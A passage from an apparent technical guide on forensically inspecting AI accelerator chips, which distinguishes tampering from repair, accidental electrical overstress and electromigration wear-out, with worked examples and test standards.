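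Thinned silicon is much harder to explain as maintenance. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about 775 micrometres (µm) thick, and manufacturers thin some dies before packaging. Cleaning may leave scratches a few micrometres deep, but it does not remove a hundred micrometres from one small area. The examiner can measure the thickness at points across the die, without touching it, by reflecting infrared light off its two faces. A die that is thinner everywhere may come from another production batch, but a pit over one circuit block suggests that somebody wanted to reach that block.

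The absence of thinning does not rule out tampering by the owner, because an attacker may be able to work through the unaltered back of the chip with near-infrared light. The marks left on the circuits are examined separately.

### Solder, heat and moisture

An attacker may desolder an accelerator to reach the contacts underneath or to replace it with another chip. A repair technician desolders one to fix a cracked joint or to move a good processor from a dead board to a working one. Both then usually need to replace the solder balls, a process called reballing.

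X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements by the X-rays they give off under irradiation, can reveal reballing if the new alloy differs from the original. Olney noted that most of the industry has moved to lead-free solder, so tin-lead balls under a recent accelerator are unlikely to be original. If the workshop used the same alloy as the factory, the examiner can cut through a few joints and look at the layer of copper-tin compound where the solder meets the copper. This layer forms while the solder is molten and thickens slowly afterwards, so a reballed joint may have a thinner layer on the board side than joints on nearby components, or a layer with a different structure. Thickness is a poor measure of a joint's age, because growth in service is roughly proportional to the square root of time, so four years add only twice as much thickness as one, and joints age faster under a hot chip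 than under a cool one.

Neither test shows why somebody removed the package, but the identity of the parts is more useful. If the processor's electronic serial number belongs to another board, the owner has to explain a transplant or a substitution. A memory stack with a different batch code from its neighbours suggests memory replacement, though the factory may also have mixed batches. On a gaming card the memory chips sit on the board, where a workshop can replace them with ordinary soldering equipment. On most data-centre accelerators the stacks are inside the package and far more difficult to replace, so the examiner should be more sceptical of a claim of routine memory repair.

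Soldering can also damage a package that nobody intended to open. According to Electronic Design, plastic absorbs moisture from the air during storage, and the heat of soldering drives this moisture outward, weakening the bonds between layers and building up pressure. The resulting cracking is called "popcorning". Olney gives peak soldering temperatures of 220 to 235 °C for older tin-lead packages and 240 to 260 °C for lead-free ones. Saturated steam has a pressure of about 25 atmospheres at 225 °C and 39 at 250 °C, so a modest rise in temperature greatly increases the possible load on a damp package. Factories prevent this damage by baking chips dry and sealing them in moisture-proof bags, but a workshop may heat a board soon after taking it from a humid room, without baking it first.

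An attacker who heats a damp package can cause the same popcorning as a repair. Popcorning shows that the package was damp and got hot quickly, but the examiner needs other evidence to find out who heated it. The position of the damage can rule out some explanations. Pressure from trapped moisture usually opens a gap inside the package, often in the middle of a weak layer, whereas a blade starts from an edge and tends to leave a mark where it entered.

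### Cracked dies and joints

Olney reported that bending a circuit board, or removing components from it, can crack solder balls without visible damage. A part moved to a new board may pass its electrical test there but fail later, especially after a fall or vibration. When someone bends or drops a board, joints near the corners of a large package often crack first, because the package is too stiff to bend with the board. A row of cracked corner joints with original solder is therefore a reason to look for a bent frame or a loose mounting screw.

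Large packages can also crack without mishandling. Lin and Landin's *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, a white paper from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher, lists soldering, the hardening of the underfill, and repeated heating and cooling as sources of stress that can warp the package enough to crack the die or break its connections. The risk has grown as packages have become larger and thinner.

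Silicon is brittle, so its strength depends mostly on its worst surface flaw. For a long, shallow crack of depth *a*, the stress at which the silicon breaks is approximately

*σ* = *K* / (1.12 √(π*a*)),

where *K* is the fracture toughness, about 0.9 megapascals times the square root of a metre for silicon. A crack 5 µm deep gives a breaking stress of about 200 megapascals, and one 50 µm deep about 64. A scraper that leaves the deeper crack has removed two thirds of the strength the die would have with the shallower one. The chip may still work that evening. It can then break months later, when the package warps in normal use or a technician tightens the cooler to the correct setting.

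The examiner can often trace the crack to its starting point from the broken surface, which is usually smooth near that point and rougher further away. Fine ridges spread outward in the direction the crack travelled, and the examiner follows them back. A crack that starts at a chipped edge beside a blade mark points to a tool, and one that starts where the paste has been squeezed thin under one side of the cooler points to uneven clamping. The crack's direction across the die is weaker evidence than its starting point, because crystal planes guide cracks in silicon. If the die has shattered, the examiner may not be able to find the starting point.

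### The repair trade in AI accelerators

A reworked accelerator is less suspicious if owners often have accelerators repaired. The best public figures on repairs come from China, where US export controls prevent Nvidia from legally repairing or replacing restricted chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small firms that repair AI chips, mainly Nvidia's H100 and A100. One firm was repairing up to 500 chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) each, and another could handle up to 200. Together they could repair up to 8,400 chips a year.

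Their services included diagnosing and repairing faults in boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. Industry sources told Reuters that a heavily used accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. These are the firms' own figures, and the report does not break them down by type of work, so they don't show how often chips were reballed or delidded. Many of the jobs may have been repairs to fans and regulators, which leave the processor untouched.

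GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) also describes repair shops that salvage processors and other silicon from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. One person its reporters met in China considered desoldering and reballing a processor a minor job. A mismatch between a processor and its board could therefore have a commercial explanation, at least where this trade exists.

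James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. At such prices, an owner who might have scrapped a failed accelerator when prices were lower has good reason to pay for a second or third repair.

Independent repair is a weaker explanation outside China, where Reuters' sources said Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. An owner who sent an accelerator to an independent workshop while its warranty was valid should have a reason, such as urgency or a refused claim. Independent repair is unsurprising for a four-year-old chip bought second-hand.

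Missing paperwork is harder to interpret. The repair firms in the Reuters report would not give their names because they feared attention from US or Chinese authorities, although the repairs are legal in China. An honest customer of such a firm might therefore have no usable invoice. Test records could serve as evidence instead. One firm tested repaired chips in a room for 256 servers, under conditions like those of a data centre. If a workshop kept its test results, their dates and serial numbers would be better evidence than the owner's recollection.

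### Test standards for counterfeit and refurbished parts

Laboratories can use SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) to recognise reused, relabelled or copied chips. It applies to parts that have no documented path back to their manufacturer or that concern buyers for other reasons. In the overview *SAE AS6171* (2022), Azarian, chair of the responsible committee, counted 69 defects that the standard treats as signs of counterfeiting, including damaged contacts, traces of an earlier marking, wrong materials and broken bond wires.

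The standard matches the tests to the risk. CALCE (2017), an electronics-reliability centre at the University of Maryland, gives target confidences of 65 percent for moderate risk, 80 percent for high and 90 percent for critical. A test plan's score is the average confidence of detecting each defect relevant to that type of part. The score is therefore for planning, and a laboratory should not quote it as the chance that its verdict on a particular chip is correct. For example, tests that catch each defect with a probability of 65 percent would miss a fake with one defect 35 percent of the time, but would miss a fake with three independent defects only about 4 percent of the time.

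The methods also don't fully suit accelerators. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) concentrates on parts with metal leads and notes that other types may need additional inspections and criteria. An accelerator package has solder balls instead of leads. Azarian's sample test set for complex parts at moderate risk included visual inspection, X-ray methods, opening the package and a basic electrical test, but not acoustic microscopy, so a laboratory that followed only this set could miss a hidden gap under a lid.

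Richman (2022) described a blind trial of such testing in which laboratories received authentic and counterfeit parts and reported which of the 69 defects they saw. Standards-based testing was effective, and visual inspection worked particularly well, but the laboratories differed substantially in the defects they reported. Two laboratories may therefore agree that a chip is not original but disagree about the scraped resin or residue needed to judge whether it was tampered with.

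Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, published what they called the first quantitative data on counterfeit testing. The laboratory's methods detected relabelled and copied parts, but two of the copied types had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected. Richman (2026), in *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis*, cites a separate evaluation in which three systems that identify counterfeits from their electrical behaviour had an overall accuracy of 97 percent. That figure combines missed fakes with false alarms, and an inspector needs to know the two rates separately.

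Laboratories in these trials judged whether a part was authentic, not whether its package had been repaired or attacked, so the results do not give an error rate for the second judgement. A reballed, relabelled chip sold as new is counterfeit under the standard, but in a tampering inspection, refurbishment may be the innocent explanation for its condition.

SAE International's *SAE AS6171* did not cover deliberate alteration when Azarian described it, although the committee was working on methods for it. Azarian defined a tampered part as one altered to perform a hidden function or to depart from its expected performance. A chip that an attacker opened only to read a key, and that still worked as before, might not meet this definition. A test report also does not establish the owner's purpose. According to the standard, laboratories can gather data for a possible legal finding of fraudulent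 intent, but the standard does not make that finding itself.

### Comparing the explanations

For most traces, the examiner needs a further test on which repair and attack would be expected to differ.

| Trace | Deliberate explanation | Innocent explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilled pit in a moulded security chip | Entry to read or alter the die | Cosmetic filling of damaged resin | X-ray and infrared spectrum of the filling; does the pit reach the die? |
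| Corroded pads in a moulded chip | Decapsulation with acid | Residue from cleaning, or leaked coolant | Trace the residue from the pins inward; check the resin over the die |
| Broken or melted bond wires | Damage during entry | Moisture, overheating, relabelling by laser | Compare with X-rays from before opening; look for gaps and a ground surface |
| New thermal material, no lid by design | Access to the back of the die | Routine change of paste or cooler | Image and measure the back of the die |
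| New adhesive under a lid | Access to the back of the die | Repair of an overheating chip | Temperature log before and after; workshop records |
| Scratched silicon | Preparation of the surface for access | Scraping off paste, transport | Depth and direction of scratches; thickness map |
| Locally thinned silicon | Access to a particular circuit | Earlier laboratory work on the die | Position compared with the chip's layout; examination of the circuits below |
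| Different solder balls | Removal to reach contacts or substitute a chip | Reballing, or transplant from a dead board | Serial numbers; repair date; joints on nearby parts |
| Gap between layers | Prying or heating during entry | Moisture, warping, a failed fan | Shape and position of the gap; units from the same rack |
| Cracked die | Slip of a tool during entry | Drop, bent board, uneven clamping, earlier repair | Starting point of the crack; material inside it |

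Traces that each have an innocent explanation may still be hard to explain together. A change of thermal paste can explain scratched silicon, and a drop can explain cracked corner joints. If the chip also has new solder balls, an innocent explanation requires a third event, which should appear in the records.

### A relidded accelerator with a cracked die

Suppose an owner returns a lidded accelerator that stopped responding after 31 months. The owner states in writing that it overheated and that nobody ever opened it. The laboratory finds a short circuit on the main supply. One corner of the lid has a small dent, and the adhesive along its edge is glossy, while that on eight reference units from several batches is matt. An acoustic scan shows a gap beneath the dented corner.

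Both parties watch the laboratory remove the lid. The examiner starts at the corner opposite the old tool marks so that new marks cannot cover them. Beneath the glossy adhesive are remains of a matt one with parallel cuts across it. The glossy adhesive has flowed into the cuts, so somebody cut the original adhesive before applying the new one. The lid has therefore been off before, contrary to the owner's statement, although the owner may not know this if the work took place before purchase or a contractor arranged it.

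The reference units have soft metal between the lid and the die, but this accelerator has paste. According to the temperature log, the die ran at 68 °C under full load for the first 14 months, then climbed to 92 °C over the next five. The accelerator went offline for nine days in month 19 and afterwards ran at 82 °C. The climb suggests that the original metal layer was failing, which would be a good reason for a repair. The later temperature, 14 °C above the original one, is about what the change from metal to paste would produce. If the die had run at a steady 68 °C until somebody removed the lid, the repair explanation would be much weaker.

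The crack crosses the die from a chipped edge next to the dented corner, and the ridges on the crack's surface lead back to that edge. Only the first two millimetres of the crack contain paste. Most likely, the blade chipped the die in month 19, a short crack took up some of the fresh paste, and a year of heating and cooling extended the crack until it damaged the wiring. The paste is only supporting evidence, because it can also creep into an older or newer crack while the device is in use.

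The laboratory then looks for signs of access to the circuits. The die is as thick as those of the reference units at every measured point, and it still has its factory finish beneath a few shallow scratches. When shown the adhesive, the owner produces a workshop's invoice for those nine days. The physical evidence supports a clumsy thermal repair that eventually made the chip fail. Someone could still have observed the circuits through the silicon during those nine days, so there is reason to question the workshop and examine the area around the key storage.

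Suppose the thickness map also shows a polished pit two millimetres across, directly above the key storage. The temperature log and the invoice would still explain why somebody removed the lid, and the workshop's blade might still have started the crack, but none of this would explain the pit. The laboratory would have to stop cutting near the pit, preserve its surface and examine the circuits underneath.

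## Telling the cause of burnt and overheated circuits

An accelerator can also have a burn inside an intact package. A power fault, a failed repair and a deliberate electrical attack can all melt the same small area of silicon and metal. The examiner can usually find the burn and often describe how it formed, but needs information from the board, the server and other chips to identify which event caused it.

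### How voltage, current and heat damage a chip

In each transistor, an insulating layer at most a few nanometres thick separates the gate, which controls the current, from the silicon beneath. Too much voltage punches a conducting hole through this layer, a failure called dielectric rupture. Thinner layers are more vulnerable, according to the chip maker Semtech. The hole may be too small to see under an optical microscope.

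Excess voltage can also force current backwards through a junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of silicon. EESemi's *EOS and ESD* explains why the damage concentrates at one point. The power that heats the junction is

*P* = *I* *V*,

where *I* is the current and *V* the voltage at which the junction breaks down. When one spot gets hot enough, its resistance falls, so it draws more of the current and gets hotter still, until the silicon melts at about 1,414 °C. The melted junction often remains as a short circuit.

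According to *Electrical Overstress* (Welsher, 2012), too much voltage generally damages the places where breakdown occurs, too much current melts wires, and too much power melts larger areas. Copper melts at 1,085 °C and aluminium at 660 °C, and the molten metal can leave a gap in the wire or bridge to the next one. A single event can cause all of this damage, because a ruptured insulator may let through the current that then melts the wires above it.

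Melting points help show where the heat came from. Hot air from a repair tool melts solder across the whole package but leaves copper and silicon solid. A failed coolant pump does not melt them either, since processors normally slow down and then shut off at around 100 °C. Melted copper inside the die therefore means a strong current flowed there. Package resin chars at a few hundred degrees. Charring centred on one spot of the die suggests heat from inside, while charring that fades inward from the edge of the board suggests a fire outside.

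### Pulse length and the size of the burn

Heat takes time to spread. In a time *t* it travels roughly

*L* = √(*αt*),

where *α*, the thermal diffusivity, is about 0.9 square centimetres per second for silicon at room temperature. Heat therefore spreads about 3 micrometres (µm) in 100 nanoseconds and 300 µm in a millisecond. An electrostatic discharge (ESD), the sudden transfer of charge between two objects at different voltages, is usually over in less than a microsecond and tends to leave a pinpoint. A faulty power supply can act for milliseconds or longer and melt a whole circuit block.

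Wunsch and Bell (1968), in *Determination of Threshold Failure Levels of Semiconductor Diodes and Transistors*, measured how much pulse power diodes and transistors could survive. *ESD Simulation with Wunsch Bell based Behavior Modeling Methodology* (2011) explains that failure power depends on pulse length differently for very short pulses than for longer ones. In the usual model, the power needed to destroy a junction is proportional to 1/*t* for very short pulses, when almost no heat escapes, and to 1/√*t* for longer ones, where *t* is the pulse length. For still longer pulses, it levels off because heat escapes as fast as it arrives. In the 1/√*t* range, a junction that fails at 100 watts after one microsecond would fail at about 10 watts after 100 microseconds. The longer pulse delivers ten times the energy and usually leaves a larger burn.

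Banerjee (2001) cites a similar rule for thin metal lines under short pulses,

*j*²*t* = 10⁸ A²s/cm⁴,

where *j* is the current density at which the line fails. The rule assumes failure at 300 °C and no escape of heat. For a line 10 µm wide and 1 µm thick, it gives about 3 amperes for a pulse of 100 nanoseconds and 0.3 amperes for one of 10 microseconds. An examiner who finds such a line fused can calculate the combination of current and time, but cannot tell from that alone whether a large current flowed briefly or a smaller one for longer.

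The model also leaves out how quickly the pulse rises, which Welsher's *Rethinking Electrical Overstress* describes as an important influence on where and how a chip fails. Two pulses with the same energy can therefore damage different circuits.

### Locating the burn

Leaking junctions and damaged insulators give off faint light, much of it near-infrared, when current flows through them. An emission microscope records this light with a very sensitive camera and overlays it on an image of the circuits. In a flip-chip package, the camera can record the light through the back of the die. Some of the light may come from healthy transistors that a fault elsewhere has forced into an abnormal state, so the examiner needs to compare the image with one of a reference unit under the same voltages.

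A short circuit between two metal wires gets warm but emits almost no light, so thermal methods work better for finding it. One is lock-in thermography, which located the crack in the Apple processor.

Texas Instruments' *Final 8D Report* (2024) gives a typical example. A robot manufacturer had returned three controller chips. About 50 of 31,244 chips of that type had failed after months or a year of normal use. The packages looked sound, but curve tracing showed that several contacts were shorted to ground. The analysts opened one chip and saw nothing wrong on the surface of the die, but a thermal camera showed a hot spot. They then removed the layers one by one and found a burn at the level of the silicon.

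The company judged electrical overstress the most likely cause and asked the customer to look for its source on the board. The customer had already heated failing chips with a repair tool, touched the circuit with probes and run it hot. During this work, the resistance between one contact and ground fell from 330,000 to 3,300 ohms. If this happened to the chip the analysts opened, part of the burn may have formed after the robot stopped.

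Powering a chip in the laboratory can also destroy the fault the examiner is looking for. *A Novel Approach for Fault Detection and Failure Analysis of CMOS Copper* (2026) describes short circuits in sensors for ALICE, a particle detector at CERN. The researchers located the shorts with a thermal camera and confirmed by cross-section that they lay between the top two copper layers. Moderate currents burned through 89 percent of the shorts and the sensors then worked, although some shorts later came back. An examiner who raises the current too quickly may likewise burn out the short, leaving a working chip with a new burn.

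### Why analysts use the term EIPD

The sensors also show that a burn does not prove anybody exceeded a chip's limits. The root cause of their damage was a manufacturing fault, which then led current to burn the metal. Analysts have often labelled any such damage "electrical overstress" (EOS), which sounds to a customer like an accusation of misuse.

The Industry Council on ESD Target Levels, a group of chip makers and their customers, tried to settle the terminology in its White Paper 4, *Understanding Electrical Overstress* (2016), which the standards body JEDEC also published as JEP174. Under its definition, a chip suffers electrical overstress (EOS) when its voltage, current or power exceeds a maximum rating and this causes immediate damage, a malfunction or hidden damage that shortens its life. The manufacturer sets the rating, sometimes well below the level that does harm and sometimes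 close to it. An examiner therefore needs to know both the rating and the actual stress before calling a burn EOS.

Until then, the council recommends the term EIPD, which covers melted silicon, fused wires, burnt packages and similar damage. As Welsher noted, the analyst who first sees a burn often does not know the chip's limits or what happened to it in service, and a defective chip can burn within its limits.

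The council surveyed more than 80 companies. Respondents attributed over 20 percent of all failures, and 30 percent of electrical failures, to EOS, making it the largest known cause of returns. They most often blamed "powered handling", which includes connecting parts while the power is on, switching on supplies in the wrong order and applying too much voltage. Over 40 percent said the damage most commonly occurred in the field. These are the companies' own diagnoses. According to Gaertner in *Year in Review*, the survey also showed that few cases of EOS-like damage are ever completely resolved.

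The share of EOS damage due to static electricity is particularly uncertain. The council concluded from the survey that it is very small, but Welsher's earlier slides cite an estimate from Analog Devices that up to half of supposed EOS failures come from charged circuit boards. Part of the disagreement may come from laboratories mistaking board discharges for power faults. Under either estimate, a burnt chip is an ordinary kind of return.

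### Different events that leave the same burn

Gaertner, of the chip maker Infineon, compared a chip that had failed in the field with two chips burnt in the laboratory. One received a 15-kilovolt pulse like a discharge from a person, with a current of about 10 amperes. The other carried a steady 300 milliamperes, twice its maximum rating. The damage looked so similar that Gaertner could not decide which stress had caused the field failure. Gaertner concluded that failure analysis yields a "damage signature" but does not reveal the root cause.

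Very different currents can deposit similar amounts of energy in a chip. The standard model of a charged person is a 100-picofarad capacitor that discharges through 1,500 ohms. Charged to 15 kilovolts, the capacitor holds 1.5 microcoulombs. If the chip limits the voltage across itself to 10 volts, the discharge deposits about 15 microjoules in it. A steady 300 milliamperes at the same voltage deposits that much energy in 5 microseconds.

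Hang, Kou and colleagues (2002) were more optimistic in *Physical failure analysis to distinguish EOS and ESD failures*. They examined failures from the field and from simulations, and found that careful physical analysis could separate the two causes "to a great extent", even when the electrical symptoms were identical. This is compatible with Gaertner's example if most discharges leave small marks and most power faults leave large ones, but strong discharges and mild power faults leave marks of similar size.

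Circuit boards widen this overlap because they store much more charge than a single chip. In *Real-World Charged Board Model (CBM) Failures*, Olney, Gifford and colleagues investigated an amplifier chip that failed on 6.7 percent of a customer's boards. Each board carried five of these chips, and only the one in position five failed. Emission microscopy traced the failure to a protective diode with melted metal. Standard discharge tests on loose chips did not reproduce the damage, even at 3,000 volts. After the analysts soldered chips to a test board, charging the board to 500 volts reproduced the damage, and 625 volts caused damage that could easily be mistaken for EOS. The source was a plastic socket beside position five that had charged to as much as 1,400 volts during assembly.

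In a second case, a signal processor had obvious burns about 10 µm wide on its supply wires, but they had not cut the wires and did not explain the failure. The discharge that caused them had also damaged the insulation of transistors elsewhere on the die. Charge collected in the damaged insulation during use, and days to months later the transistors stuck in one state. An examiner who stopped at the visible burns would have correctly identified the discharge but misunderstood how it caused the failure.

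Some damage also grows after the original event. *Failure Analysis and Field Failures* (2007) disputes a manufacturer's conclusion that overstress had damaged a small computer chip. The damage included a deep "fountain" where aluminium and silicon had mixed, but a small spot nearby pointed to a static discharge. The mixing showed that the chip had kept working for some time before it shorted. In *Electric Field Control*, Stevens describes the same sequence in chips that were slightly damaged at the factory and later burned under normal power. Stevens, who has investigated over 700 product failures, attributes most unexplained cases to discharges from boards and cables. This claim is broad, and Stevens invented a method for preventing such discharges, but the mechanism is well supported.

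Other burns start without an electrical surge. *Non-EOS root causes of EOS-like damage* (Righter, Wolfe and Hajjar, 2014) collects cases in which the damage looked like EOS but the cause lay in packaging, manufacturing or testing. For example, if a layer inside a package separates, heat can no longer escape properly and the circuits may overheat at a normal load. Years of current and heat can also weaken a wire until it fails.

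### Burns in a tampering inspection

An attacker can burn a chip on purpose, or by accident while disturbing its power supply. *PMFault* (2023) reports that deliberate overvoltage permanently destroyed two server processors. This kind of burn can occur without scraped resin or a lifted lid, so an intact package does not rule out a deliberate act.

The same burn can also happen by accident. A voltage regulator that short-circuits internally can put its full input of 12 or 48 volts on a processor built for about one volt. A repair technician can leave a solder bridge between two contacts, use an ungrounded soldering iron or plug in a board while the power is on. IEEE gives an illustrative scenario in which a server processor shows overstress after a technician plugs in a charged network cable, and the chip supplier and the board assembler blame each other.

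Severe burning can also erase earlier marks. A melted area 200 µm across may destroy a cut wire or an added connection a few micrometres long. Marks on the back of the die are more likely to survive, because up to several hundred micrometres of silicon separate them from the circuits. The examiner should therefore map the back surface before removing any silicon, and then search the rim of the burn, where melted material meets undamaged wiring. If a wire ends in a clean, straight cut just outside the melted area, heat is unlikely to have made the cut.

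The location of a burn is usually more informative than its size. Most surges enter through an outside contact and damage the protective circuits behind it or the nearest supply wires. A burn far from all of these needs another explanation, such as a manufacturing defect or current applied directly inside the die.

A burn over the key storage may be accidental, though it looks especially suspicious because this circuit may occupy less than a thousandth of the die. Burns do not fall at random. Keys are often stored in tiny fuses that the manufacturer programs with a raised voltage, sometimes through a dedicated supply contact, and a fault on that contact could burn the fuses. The examiner should trace the path from the burn to the contact, then check whether anything on the board could have supplied the necessary voltage. If the contact is tied to ground on the owner's board, an accidental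 surge is much less likely.

### Reproducing the damage

Gaertner noted that controlled experiments can often reproduce a damage signature. In an inspection, the laboratory would list the plausible events, recreate each on reference units and compare the damage with that on the returned chip. It should raise the stress in small steps, because too much stress melts the features that might distinguish one event from another.

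The reference units need to sit on the same type of board as the returned chip. When Olney and colleagues cut their test board in half, the same short circuit took 625 volts instead of 500. The signal processor in their second case withstood more than 2,500 volts as a loose chip but burned at 250 volts on the customer's board. They attributed the difference to the board's large areas of copper and the chip's many supply contacts. An accelerator has far more of these contacts.

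If an experiment reproduces the damage, the event it simulates could have been the cause, but other events may reproduce the damage equally well. Gaertner's field failure resembled the results of both experiments. The laboratory should therefore test at least one innocent explanation as thoroughly as the suspected attack, and have someone compare the burns without knowing which experiment produced them. The case for one event is much stronger if it is the only plausible one that reproduces the location, the melted layers and the electrical fault. Each trial may destroy an accelerator, so cost limits the number of trials.

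### Board records and repeated failures

Many voltage regulators store a fault code and sometimes the last measured voltage and current, which can show which part of the board failed first. If the voltage rose before the current did, the regulator probably damaged the processor. If the current rose first at a normal voltage, the processor probably shorted by itself and may then have overloaded the regulator. Without such a record, a burnt regulator is consistent with either sequence. The owner controls the server's logs, so the inspector should compare them with the regulator's fault codes and with records from the building's power system.

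Repeated damage also helps to separate causes. Burns behind the same supply contact in four of a server's eight accelerators point first to the shared supply. Repeated chip failures in one board position, as with the amplifiers, suggest a local problem with the board or its assembly. Repetition does not rule out tampering, because someone who attacks many chips in the same way also leaves a pattern. The examiner then has to check whether the pattern fits the wiring, the repair dates or what the owner knew about which chips the inspector wanted.

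Timing matters most for chips selected for inspection. Suppose one percent of accelerators burn in a normal year, an inspector selects 60, and the owner has two weeks to deliver them. The expected number of burns in those two weeks is

60 × 0.01 × 14/365 ≈ 0.023.

If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one burnt chip would be about 2 percent, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 4,000. But removing and packing the boards could raise the failure rate, and one power surge could damage several chips at once. Two burnt chips would still justify a full investigation, especially if unselected chips in the same servers survived.

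### Sharing information under ANSI/ESD SP27.1

The car industry has a procedure for getting this kind of information from companies that may blame one another. VDA QMC's *EOS* (2024), from the quality centre of the German car industry's association, explains that a supplier cannot find the root cause alone, partly because it often knows too little about the failed part's history. In the United States, car makers and their suppliers wrote a common procedure that became ANSI/ESD SP27.1. The EOS/ESD Association's *Standard Practice for the Recommended Information Flow for Potential EOS Issues* (2018) sets out what the car maker, the supplier of the electronic module and the chip maker should each contribute when a part has EIPD. The association's *ANSI/ESD SP27.1-2024* (2024) keeps the same levels of support.

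Gaertner's slides define the levels, which could be adapted to inspections of AI chips as follows.

| Level | Use in the car industry | Information shared | Comparable inspection case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Single production failure within 12 months, with no sign of a pattern | Standard | One burnt accelerator from ordinary service |
| 1B | Single failure in a safety-relevant use, in design or production checks, or during launch | Additional | One burnt accelerator that the inspector had selected |
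| 2 | Repeated failures of one component | Extensive | Several burnt accelerators from one owner or server type |

Most EIPD cases fall into level 1A. The system saves effort by reserving the most extensive support for cases with more than one damaged part. This suits a manufacturer that wants to reduce its failure rate, but an inspector may need just as much information about a single chip if it could have held incriminating records.

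Gaertner's list for a root-cause analysis includes the usual handling history and symptoms, plus the board's circuit diagrams, the order in which its supplies switch on and, if possible, a working system for comparison. Gaertner also asks whether the system works with a new part. Replacing the processor on an accelerator board would destroy the original solder joints, so the examiner should wait until the processor has been removed for other reasons, then measure the board's supply voltages with a test load before fitting a new one.

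The procedure relies on all parties wanting to find the cause. An owner who burned a chip deliberately does not want it found, and a server maker may not want to admit that a regulator was faulty. The inspector therefore needs the right to demand board designs and power records from the companies that hold them. Even with these records, the Industry Council warns, the root cause may be impossible to determine when only one unit failed or nobody knows the conditions of the failure. In such cases the laboratory should report EIPD, with its location and probable current path, and state that the cause is undetermined.

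## Recognising electromigration and other wear-out

A laboratory can partly test an owner's claim that an accelerator wore out, because each wear mechanism damages particular places in the chip, and how long it takes depends on load and temperature in a roughly known way.

### How electromigration breaks a wire

Electromigration is the movement of metal atoms in a wire caused by electric current. Electrons collide with the atoms and push some of them in the direction of electron flow, opposite to the conventional current. Engineers call this push the electron wind. In copper wires, the atoms travel mainly along the boundaries between crystal grains and along the wire's capped surface (Sapatnekar, 2026, *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*).

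A thin barrier layer around each copper wire stops atoms from passing through the vias into the next layer. Atoms therefore leave the cathode end, where electrons enter, without being replaced, and accumulate at the anode end. This puts the metal at the cathode end under tension, and when the tension reaches a critical value, a void opens that raises the wire's resistance and can eventually break the circuit. At the anode end, the compressed metal may push into the insulation as an extrusion, which can short the wire to its neighbour.

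In *Investigation on Electromigration-Induced Failure and Reservoir Effect in AlCu Interconnects*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) passed 1.45 to 5.3 milliamperes through aluminium-copper wires at 200 to 250 °C. Voids started beside a via, where the wire met its barrier layer, and spread across the cathode end. The resistance changed slowly at first, then jumped, then rose steadily as the current detoured through the thin barrier. In their simulation of one test, the first void formed after 119 hours and the wire failed at 136 hours. A wire can therefore be wearing out for most of its life without anything unusual appearing in the server's logs.

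The void's position affects how the chip fails. According to *Recent Progress in Physics-Based Modeling of Electromigration in Integrated Circuit Interconnects*, a void under a via can cut the connection early, whereas one above a via grows until the added resistance disturbs the circuit. Current in a power-supply wire mostly flows one way, so a void there should be near the cathode end. In a signal wire the current alternates, which reverses some of the damage, and voids can form at either end.

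Short wires can be immune. The atoms that pile up at the anode end push back, and in a short wire this back-stress can balance the electron wind before a void opens. The condition for immunity is

*jL* < (*jL*)crit,

where *j* is the current density and *L* the length of the wire. *Chip-Level Electromigration Reliability Evaluation with Multiple On-Die Variation Effects* (2017) gives critical values of 2,000 to 10,000 amperes per centimetre for modern copper wires. At one million amperes per square centimetre, the longest immune wire would therefore be between 20 and 100 µm long. An isolated wire 5 µm long would need at least 4 million amperes per square centimetre to fail this way. If the design never puts that much current there, the examiner should look for another cause.

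This rule holds only for a wire with a single segment. In a line with several connected segments, stress builds up across all of them. Sapatnekar cites measurements in which the segment nearer the cathode broke first even though it carried less current. The examiner therefore needs to trace the whole line within its metal layer before calling any part of it immune.

### Black's equation

Engineers estimate a wire's life with an equation that James Black of Motorola developed in the late 1960s:

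*MTTF* = *A j*⁻ⁿ exp(*E*ₐ / *kT*).

*MTTF* is the mean time to failure, although Black's original version gave the median. *A* is a constant for the wire's material and construction, *j* is the current density, and *n* is an exponent for how strongly current shortens life. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move to a new position. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and *T* is the wire's temperature in kelvins.

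Assume that *n* is 2 and *E*ₐ is 0.9 electronvolts. Raising the temperature from 85 to 105 °C, or from 358 to 378 kelvins, divides the median life by

exp[(0.9 / 8.62 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/358 − 1/378)] ≈ 4.7.

Doubling the current density divides it by 4, and doing both divides it by about 19.

The value of *n* depends on which stage takes longest. Before a void opens, the tension at the blocked end grows in proportion to *j*√*t*, where *t* is time, so the time to reach the critical tension is proportional to 1/*j*². *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (2026) likewise gives *n* = 2 for wires whose life depends on when the void forms. An existing void grows at a rate roughly proportional to *j*, which gives *n* = 1. Measured values usually lie between 1 and 2.

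Manufacturers find these constants by running test wires so hot and at such high currents that they fail within hours, then extrapolating to years of normal use. The extrapolation magnifies small errors in the constants. With an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts, a wire lasts about 56,000 times longer at 85 °C than at 300 °C, but with 0.8 it lasts only 17,000 times longer. The equation is therefore better for comparing two operating histories than for predicting when a particular chip will fail.

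Even identical wires fail at different times. Their lifetimes usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the lifetimes form a bell curve. The fraction that has failed by time *t* is

*F* = Φ(ln(*t* / *t*₅₀) / *σ*),

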